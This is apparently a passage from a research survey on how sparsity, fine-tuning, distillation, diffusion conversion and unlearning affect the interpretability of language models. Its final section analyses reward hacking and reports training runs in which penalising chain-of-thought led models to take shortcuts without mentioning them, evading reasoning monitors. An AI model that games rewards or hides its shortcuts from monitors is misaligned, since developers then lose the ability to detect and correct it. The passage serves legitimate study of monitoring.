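2. A second neuron in the same MLP is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
3. A later attention head uses the first neuron to locate the opening mark.
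4. The head copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string. A positive value favours a double closing mark and a negative value a single one.

The main components of this circuit have only 41 edges to the rest of the network, including the nine in the circuit. Gao and colleagues are therefore optimistic that someone could find the circuit by following connections, without knowing the task in advance.

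A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far and compares the result with a threshold. Two open brackets among 20 tokens give an average of 0.1, but among 80 tokens they give 0.025, less than the 0.05 from a single bracket among 20. The model should therefore give a long nested list only one closing bracket. The full model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. Correctly predicting the full model's behavior on new inputs is better evidence for an explanation than finding a small circuit.

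Gao and colleagues chose the circuits they traced partly because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. The bracket circuit's main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, which would make the circuit hard to find without knowing the task. For more complex tasks, concepts were often spread over several nodes that also had other functions.

### Cost, scale and links to dense models

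At a fixed model size, increasing sparsity made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant made the circuits smaller and the predictions better. Longer training improved predictions but generally made the circuits larger.

The main obstacle is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability, partly because the training procedure leaves many neurons dead. Gao and colleagues do not expect anyone to build frontier models this way. They also had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still lists this as a challenge.

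They therefore tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model together with *bridges*, which translate activations between the two models before every attention layer and MLP. Training also rewarded accurate predictions when one model ran the early layers and the other ran the remaining layers on the translated activations.

In one test, Gao and colleagues changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model from double to single and translated this change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to produce a single closing mark. A similar test on another task had a weaker effect. These preliminary results show that the dense model has a direction that influences its choice of quotation mark, but not that it uses the same small circuit as the sparse model.

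### Small circuits that misdescribe the model

In *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026), Drori repeated the main experiment on three tasks in ordinary English. Sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model on two tasks, but only some did on the third. Drori then checked whether the circuits matched what the full models were doing, and several did not.

One test used a nonsense task where the correct next word was "when" after a woman's name and "is" after a man's. There is no reason to expect a model trained on stories to contain a circuit for this, yet pruning produced one with about 30 nodes and over 95% accuracy. Pruning needed about 10 nodes for a similar result on the real task of choosing "he" or "she". With thousands of nodes to choose from, pruning can evidently assemble a mechanism that the full model does not use.

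Another test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him". In the examples used for pruning, the two people always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite of the second. When both names had the same gender, the full model gave the right pronoun a probability of 0.81 on average. Many pruned circuits gave it a probability near zero, so they had captured the wrong rule.

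Drori replaced deleted activations with zeros instead of averages, which usually gave smaller but perhaps less faithful circuits. The results therefore don't show how often the original circuits are wrong. Drori blames the pruning method, not sparse training itself. The successful prediction about long lists supports the bracket circuit, but the 16-fold difference in size depends on automatic pruning in both the sparse and dense models, so it would be worth measuring again with a more faithful method.

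*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) avoids this problem because it does not extract circuits. The researchers ablated one nonzero weight at a time and gave a language model the passages where the predictions changed most. The language model then wrote a short rule for when the weight matters, such as near verbs of speech, and the researchers tested the rule on new text. A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied recovered at least 75% of the lost performance and restoring it everywhere else recovered at most 25%.

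| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on Python code | 15.0% |
| Sparse, trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense, same stories and architecture | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 0.4% |

The two models trained on stories give the fairest comparison. Single weights in dense models usually have tiny effects, which makes them harder to describe, but the sparse models' weights were easier to describe even among weights with effects of similar size. Still, most weights in the sparse models had no reliable rule, and a rule describes when a weight matters without explaining what it contributes.

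### Sparse attention

An attention head gives each token a set of weights over other tokens, and these weights are normally all above zero. In *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) tested models that classify texts, such as film reviews, and found no evidence that setting most of these weights to exactly zero makes it easier to see which words a model relied on.

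Attention usually applies to internal activations, which already combine information from many words, so a zero weight on one position doesn't mean that the word there had no influence. Meister and colleagues measured how widely each activation's sources were spread, on a scale from 0 (one word has all the influence) to 1 (all words have equal influence). For a transformer on film reviews, the score was 0.76 with ordinary attention and 0.72 with sparse attention. In their film-review tests, attention weights also agreed less with other measures of word importance as attention became sparser.

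They also report that influence spread over more words as attention became sparser. This is puzzling, because under their definition of the sparsity setting, their correlations indicate the opposite.

Newer studies count the components a circuit needs rather than identifying which words matter. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) added a gate to every connection between two tokens in every attention head of GPT-2 and the seven-billion-parameter OLMo. A closed gate blocks the connection completely. They then trained the models further to minimise the number of open gates while keeping the prediction loss close to its original value. The loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50 in GPT-2, with 0.22% of the connections still open, and from 2.25 to about 2.29 in OLMo, with 0.44% still open.

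Draye and colleagues then looked for the smallest set of components that explained 90% of each model's preference for the right answer. Across several tasks, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections. In one test, where GPT-2 had to copy a sequence of letters, the number of heads fell from 61 to 9.

Some of the reduction in connections is automatic, since the sparse GPT-2 has about 450 times fewer connections in total. The reduction in heads is more informative, because the training removed no heads. However, Draye and colleagues compared the sparse models with the original ones, so the experiment does not separate the effect of sparsity from that of further training.

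The sparse version is easier to analyse from scratch, but the analysis may not apply to the original model. Although the two make similar predictions, the sparse version copies letters with 9 attention heads, while the original seems to need 61. Someone who wants to explain a deployed model this way would have to deploy the sparse version.

### Sparse activations and monosemantic neurons

Limiting how many neurons are active at once should encourage each neuron to specialise. An early attempt used SoLU, an activation function that concentrates activity without forcing it to zero. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, point out that SoLU could hide polysemantic neurons by weakening their activations instead of eliminating them. In their five-layer model trained on children's stories, only the eight most active of each MLP's 8,192 neurons pass on their output for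 any token.

A language model described the passages that activated a neuron most, then used the description to predict whether the neuron was active in other passages. The neuron's score measured how well the model predicted this, and guessing would score 0.5.

| Model | Neurons per MLP | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse activations | 8,192 | 0.866 |
| Dense, same width | 8,192 | 0.667 |
| Dense, same prediction loss | 1,024 | 0.605 |

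Extra width alone explains little of the improvement, but the sparse model needed eight times as many neurons per MLP to match the smaller dense model's loss. In 14 of 15 further examples, a circuit of at most 50 neurons gave the next word at least 95% of its original probability, and the median circuit had 12 neurons. The comparison with the dense model covers only single neurons, so it doesn't show whether sparse activations also made the circuits smaller.

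This model can also be used to test sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The output of each MLP is exactly a sum of eight known directions, one per active neuron, which is the kind of structure an SAE is meant to find. But the SAE entry closest to each neuron's true direction had an average cosine similarity of 0.465 with it. A *transcoder*, which learns to predict an MLP's output from its input, reached 0.709. The choice of tool can therefore make a large difference even in a model built to be readable.

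A strict limit may not always be necessary. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) trained small networks with 1,024 neurons to recover 512 features from 64 numbers. Networks with the same final loss had very different numbers of monosemantic neurons, depending on the learning rate. The monosemantic neurons had negative biases, which block weak interference from other features by keeping a neuron off unless its input is strong. Starting training with negative biases reliably produced highly monosemantic networks without increasing the loss.

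An explicit penalty on activations worked about as well. An L1 penalty caused incidental polysemanticity in another toy network, but that network received only one feature at a time. Jermyn and colleagues' inputs contained eight on average, so features that shared a neuron would often have interfered with each other. Jermyn and colleagues also tried a simple way of making the weights sparse, but it substantially increased the loss.

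Results from larger networks are harder to draw conclusions from. In *Beyond Interpretability*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained an image network whose final features could not be negative. For each feature, they measured what share of the images that activated it belonged to the most common class. On a set of 100 classes, the average share was 12.3%, compared with 1.0% for ordinary features, while accuracy stayed at 66.8%. A classifier trained on the non-negative features with 90% of its labels wrong reached 48.1% accuracy, compared with 34.5% on ordinary features. But much of the difference in average share could come from how the measure treats zeros. Ordinary features are rarely exactly zero, so almost every image probably counts as activating them, which by itself would give a share of about 1%.

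Yan, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?*, fine-tuned Llama models with a penalty for similarity between the activations of different inputs. They treated this similarity as a sign of polysemantic neurons. The penalty improved the models' performance on human preferences and made activity vary more between neurons. However, rotating all the activations would mix the features on every neuron without changing the similarities, so low similarity cannot establish that neurons are monosemantic. Yan and colleagues were responding to earlier work which claimed that discouraging monosemantic neurons improves models, a question that the review *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) considers unsettled.

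### Weight decay

*Weight decay* is a much more common penalty. It shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each training step, so weights stay large only if the training data keep pushing them up. Unlike the methods above, it rarely makes anything exactly zero.

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) varied weight decay in toy networks with 1,000 features and between 10 and 100 dimensions. With strong decay, the networks stored only the most frequent features, roughly as many as they had dimensions. With little or negative decay, they stored far more features, in overlapping directions, and reached a lower loss. Negative decay here pushes each feature's vector towards a length of 1, which ordinary training does not do. If the same holds in language models, stronger decay would reduce superposition partly by removing rare features.

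Weight decay can also have the opposite effect on neurons. In one of Jermyn and colleagues' tasks, less decay gave more monosemantic neurons, probably because decay pulled the useful negative biases back towards zero too soon. These networks had more neurons than features, so every feature could have its own neuron. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) suggests that, in networks trained on text, decay also favours placing related features near each other, because this achieves good reconstruction with smaller weights.

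Training penalties may also help by removing leftover computation. Some small networks first memorise their training examples and only much later learn a general rule, which researchers call *grokking*. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) found that, in a network trained on modular arithmetic, a general circuit formed gradually while the memorised solution was still in place. The memorised solution then faded over several thousand more passes through the data. The paper attributes the fading to weight decay, because the general circuit needs smaller weights. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) gives a similar account. An analyst who studied the network before the memorised solution faded would have to disentangle two solutions to the same problem.

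However, grokking does not require weight decay. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports the same late improvement in networks trained without it, even as their weights grew. The result does not show whether those networks lose their memorised solutions as completely as networks trained with weight decay.

### Sparse circuits in ordinary models

All these methods have drawbacks, so it matters how sparse the circuits of ordinary models already are. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for circuits that handle subject-verb agreement ("The parents are", "The parent is") in Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 459,000 MLP neurons and was not trained for sparsity. About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's preference for the correct verb almost perfectly, and ablating them removed nearly all of that preference. Circuits made of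 SAE features were no smaller than those made of neurons.

Earlier studies had found neurons much less useful, which Arora and colleagues attribute to where those studies measured neurons and how they estimated each neuron's importance. Many studies used the MLP's output, after a final matrix has mixed all the neurons together. Using the neurons' activations before this step made circuits about 100 times smaller. The rest of the improvement came from a better way to estimate importance, which treats the model as linear around the current input and needs only one backward pass. Some apparent entanglement in models may therefore come from measuring them in the wrong place.

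Single neurons can also specialise without any penalty. In *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026) trained ordinary networks with one hidden layer on data from 25 clusters, each with its own rule. With ReLUs, about 16% of active neurons had weights aligned with a single cluster, and two-thirds of these got most of their activation from that cluster. With ReGLU, a gated activation function that multiplies two signals, the figures were 44% and 96%. Developers usually choose an activation function for performance, but here the choice also affected specialisation considerably. However, the clusters were well separated, unlike features in text.

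The neurons in a small circuit need not be monosemantic. Each of the 200 neurons for verb agreement could do several unrelated things in other sentences, as long as its effect on this task is consistent. The count also excludes the attention heads, which must carry information from the subject to the verb. 200 neurons can have up to 19,900 pairwise connections, while the weight-sparse circuit for closing strings has nine edges.

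An ordinary model may already be sparse enough to show which neurons to monitor or change for a known behaviour. Arora and colleagues changed Llama's answers about state capitals by steering small groups of neurons that link a city to its state. Special training seems more useful for working out how a model's parts interact, or for finding circuits without choosing a task first. The size of this advantage is uncertain because the studies use different models, tasks and definitions of a circuit. Applying Arora and colleagues' method to a weight-sparse model and a dense one with the same loss would give a direct comparison.

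## Fine-tuning, safety training and penalties on written reasoning

Developers often train a finished model further, for example to teach it a new task or make it refuse harmful requests. They may also change how it generates text, train a smaller model to imitate it, or make it forget some of its training data. This training usually doesn't use anything an interpretability researcher reads, such as a probe's output or an SAE feature, so if the model becomes harder to interpret, that is a side effect.

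Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to look for cheating. If training penalises reasoning that mentions cheating, it directly favours reasoning that doesn't, whether or not the model cheats less.

*Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* argues that improving one desirable property of an AI system often harms another. But it deliberately collects examples of harmful interactions, so it can't show whether any particular kind of training makes models harder to interpret.

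### Feature drift under fine-tuning

For *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra fine-tuned four copies of Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model that could already follow instructions. Three copies each trained on 2,000 examples of one task, and the fourth trained on 50 examples of calling software tools. Chopra then ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same test examples and passed their activations through existing SAEs for the original model.

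The table gives the average cosine similarity between the original and fine-tuned models, for both activations and SAE features, at an early and a late layer.

| Fine-tuning task | Activations, layer 7 | Features, layer 7 | Activations, layer 22 | Features, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| School mathematics | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
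| Refusing harmful requests | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Calling software tools | 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

The features drifted much more than the activations, especially in the late layer. Much of the drift happened within the first 400 examples, after which feature similarity at layer 22 was already between 0.74 and 0.79 for the first three tasks.

Chopra concludes that the features were substantially rewritten even though the activations stayed stable. But the activation and feature similarities are hard to compare. A cosine of 0.960 corresponds to an angle of 16 degrees, so an activation that keeps its length has moved by 28% of that length, which is a large change for a weak feature. These SAEs also set a feature to zero when its input is below a learned threshold. If the threshold is 1.0 and the input falls from 1.05 to 0.95, the feature drops from 1.05 to 0. A random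 change of the same size might therefore lower feature similarity about as much, but Chopra did not test this.

Chopra also found that a single direction accounted for 68% to 89% of the variation in the drift at layer 7, depending on the task. At layer 22, the leading direction accounted for only 17% to 33%. Correcting an old probe or SAE for the drift might therefore be easier in early layers.

The study's claim about safety training has much weaker support. Chopra reports that training on refusals, unlike the other tasks, mostly disrupts features in early layers, with 30 disrupted features at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22. However, these counts largely result from the procedure. Chopra selected the drift directions that switched unusually many features on or off, then listed the ten most affected features for each. Three directions met this criterion at layer 7 and one at layer 22, which gives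 30 and 10. By the similarity scores in the table, refusal training changed features more in the late layer, as the other tasks did.

Chopra also found disrupted features that seemed unrelated to the training. After training on the sentence task, four of the ten features listed at layer 22 concerned computer code. This is a small sample, and the proportion would be surprising only if code features were much rarer in the SAE as a whole.

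### Reusing the original features

These results are a good reason not to rely on an old SAE's exact activations after fine-tuning, particularly in late layers. They don't show that its labels are wrong, since a feature labelled "division" could become more active on mathematics problems and the label would still be correct. Chopra trained no new SAEs, so the study didn't test whether the fine-tuned models are harder to analyse from scratch.

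Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *SAE as a Crystal Ball* that an existing SAE can still be informative after a model is fine-tuned. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics problems and used the same SAE to compare its features before and after. The 100 features that changed most accounted for 25% of the total change. Setting the most-changed features to zero quickly lowered accuracy on a mathematics test, while zeroing random features had little effect. This suggests that the changed features are relevant to mathematics, but the control is weak because most random features would probably have been inactive on those problems.

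Zhang and colleagues could also partly predict which features fine-tuning would change. They put worked solutions in the original model's prompt and recorded which features changed. Of the 100 that changed most, 57 were also among the 100 that fine-tuning changed most. An analyst could use this method to decide which features to recheck first.

There is less evidence on circuits. *Distilled Circuits* (Haskins and Adams, 2025) cites work by Wang and colleagues in which fine-tuning changed the connections in a circuit but kept its components. If this is typical, a list of important attention heads would stay accurate for longer than a diagram of how they interact.

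### Converting language models to diffusion models

An ordinary language model writes one token at a time and can use only the text before it. A *masked diffusion model* starts with blanks and fills them in over several steps, so it can use text on both sides of a blank. Training one from scratch takes a lot of compute, so developers sometimes convert an ordinary model into one by training it further.

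Kong, Lee and Jo (2026), in *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, compared two masked diffusion models, Dream and DiffuLLaMA, with the autoregressive models they were converted from, Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA-2-7B. Two of the four tasks, name completion and choosing a later year, require only the earlier text. The other two depend on the whole sequence. In Countdown, the model combines given numbers to reach a target, and in infilling, it supplies a missing phrase between two passages.

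For each task, Kong and colleagues took 500 examples that both models in a pair got right and used Hanna and colleagues' search method to find each model's 1,000 most important connections. They measured the overlap between the two sets (shared connections divided by all connections in either set) and the average depth of the computation (the average layer number, weighted by importance).

| Task | Models | Overlap | Average depth before | Average depth after |
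|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name completion | Qwen, Dream | 0.193 | 17.5 | 20.4 |
| Name completion | LLaMA, DiffuLLaMA | 0.088 | 18.2 | 19.8 |
| Later year | Qwen, Dream | 0.290 | 18.7 | 14.4 |
| Later year | LLaMA, DiffuLLaMA | 0.054 | 17.3 | 11.7 |
| Countdown | Qwen, Dream | 0.008 | 16.5 | 4.8 |
| Countdown | LLaMA, DiffuLLaMA | 0.032 | 17.1 | 5.3 |
| Infilling | Qwen, Dream | 0.225 | 13.7 | 3.8 |
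| Infilling | LLaMA, DiffuLLaMA | 0.018 | 13.1 | 3.9 |

An overlap of 0.193 means the two models share about 324 of their 1,000 connections, and 0.008 means they share about 16. Kong and colleagues conclude that conversion largely preserves circuits when earlier text is enough to solve the task and reorganises them when it is not.

The layer depths support this conclusion better than the overlaps do. In both pairs, the computation for Countdown and infilling moved to much earlier layers, while for name completion it moved slightly later. But Qwen and Dream overlapped more on infilling than on name completion, and LLaMA and DiffuLLaMA overlapped little on any task. Neither pair was compared with a model given the same amount of further ordinary training, so some of the lost overlap may not be due to diffusion.

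The connections that survived were important. When the researchers ablated these shared connections for name completion, accuracy fell to 28%, compared with 92% when they ablated the same number of random unshared ones. But the shared connections may have been the strongest, so this doesn't rule out that some of the new ones are important too.

Kong and colleagues also tested how easily individual components can be labelled by translating each component's output directly into words. Some components in the ordinary models strongly favoured particular names or digits, but these preferences were weaker and spread over more components in the converted models. On name completion, the median score for how strongly components singled out a name fell from 0.90 in Qwen to 0.31 in Dream, and from 0.89 in LLaMA to 0.05 in DiffuLLaMA.

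Someone who labels components one at a time would therefore probably find the converted models harder to analyse from scratch. For Countdown, this may be partly because the computation moved to early layers, whose outputs are usually harder to translate directly into words. That can't explain the result for name completion, where the computation did not move to earlier layers. Conversion changes the training objective, the training data and the way the model generates text at the same time, so it's unclear which change is responsible.

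### Distillation

In *distillation*, developers train a small student model to reproduce the output probabilities of a larger teacher. The student can reach the same outputs by different internal steps. Haskins and Adams compared GPT-2 Small with its student DistilGPT2, which has six layers instead of 12. Both models had to continue a number sequence hidden in short sentences, such as "Van done in 1. Hat done in 2."

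The student had counterparts to three of the teacher's important kinds of attention head, but not to a fourth, which detects repeated items. One of the student's MLPs also seemed to combine the functions of two of the teacher's MLPs. The teacher's circuit is therefore only a rough guide to the student's.

The table shows how much the score fell when Haskins and Adams ablated each kind of head. The score is the logit of the right number minus the logit of a wrong one. The figures in brackets are the falls in logits, calculated from the models' starting scores of 6.12 and 3.75.

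| What the heads do | Fall in teacher | Fall in student |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the numbers | 33% (2.0) | 88% (3.3) |
| Move them to the end of the text | 42% (2.5) | 73% (2.7) |
| Find the next number | 35% (2.1) | 78% (2.9) |

The student depends about twice as much as the teacher on each kind of head when measured in percentages, but the differences in logits are smaller because the student started with a lower score. Haskins and Adams think the student lacks backup heads. If so, ablating single heads should be more informative in the student. They found the same general pattern in a BERT pair and in an eight-billion-parameter Llama model with a student half its size. But none of these experiments includes a small model trained without a teacher, so the cause may be the student's size rather than distillation.

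The student was not clearly harder than the teacher to analyse from scratch. When the researchers ablated everything outside the circuit, the teacher lost 19.0% of its score and the student lost 19.9%.

Haskins and Adams also propose an alignment score for how well two models' important components match. GPT-2 and DistilGPT2 scored 0.95 on the number task. GPT-2 scored 0.77 with DistilBERT, which has a different design and a different teacher, so two models can score fairly high despite large differences.

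Developers could instead train the student to preserve the teacher's mechanisms. *Circuit Distillation* (2025) describes a method that trains a student to match the teacher's internal circuits as well as its outputs. Compared with students trained on outputs alone, these students performed better and had internal mechanisms more like their teachers'. If this works for large models, more findings about a teacher should also hold for its students.

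### Unlearning

*Unlearning* is meant to remove the influence of particular training data without retraining the whole model. Developers usually check whether the model still gives the unwanted answers. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) points out that this check cannot distinguish deleted features from suppressed ones. Comparing the model's activations with those of a model retrained without the data would help, but retraining for every request is too expensive.

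*Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) examines SAE features that indicate whether a model has information about the person or thing in a prompt. Unlearning methods that train the model to do worse on the unwanted data made the "known" features less active but did not make the "unknown" features more active. This suggests that the model still recognised the names it was meant to forget.

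An analyst may therefore find traces of knowledge that no longer appears in the model's answers. But such a test depends on the features keeping their meaning during unlearning, and a fixed SAE could miss knowledge that has moved to other directions.

A *crosscoder* may help with this problem. It is a single sparse dictionary trained on the activations of two models together, so it can separate the features they share from those only one has. This avoids matching features between two separately trained SAEs, which often learn different features even from the same model. *Reviving Your MNEME* (2025) uses crosscoders to predict the side effects of unlearning and fine-tuning. No study seems to have directly measured whether unlearning makes a model harder to analyse from scratch.

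### Penalties on written reasoning

Models sometimes learn to earn high scores in training by taking shortcuts instead of doing the task properly. Researchers call this *reward hacking*. For example, a model might write code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem. If the model discusses the shortcut in its written reasoning, a developer can find it there.

Penalising reasoning that mentions a shortcut can backfire. Suppose a shortcut earns 1 point, an honest attempt earns 0.6 on average, and the grader deducts 0.5 whenever the reasoning mentions a shortcut. Taking the shortcut then earns 0.5 if the model mentions it, which is less than an honest attempt earns, but still earns 1 if the model doesn't, so training would favour taking the shortcut without mentioning it.

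*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which this seems to have happened. Developers had accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

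Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. Hacking-related terms became rarer, but signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline in hacking-related terms.

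A rough calculation shows how misleading the decline in telltale words could be. If the number of hacks rose by 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Silent hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, while hacks that the model mentioned would have fallen by only 10%, from about 89 to 80. The model may therefore have used fewer telltale words even when it mentioned a hack. Someone who counted those words would have seen a large improvement while hacking became more common. Reading the reasoning would still have revealed nearly two-thirds of the hacks, down from almost nine-tenths.

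The penalty may not have caused the rise in hacking itself. Models can learn more shortcuts during ordinary training, and the reported comparison covers only what the model wrote. Google's result also concerns written reasoning, so it is not evidence about circuits or probes. Training a model against a monitor of its internal activations raises a similar concern but would need separate tests.

Dragan and Popa give this run as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. But a policy alone does not prevent this from happening by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos's written reasoning to the reward function during training. The error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet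 4.6. An earlier error had exposed a smaller amount of Opus 4.6's reasoning.
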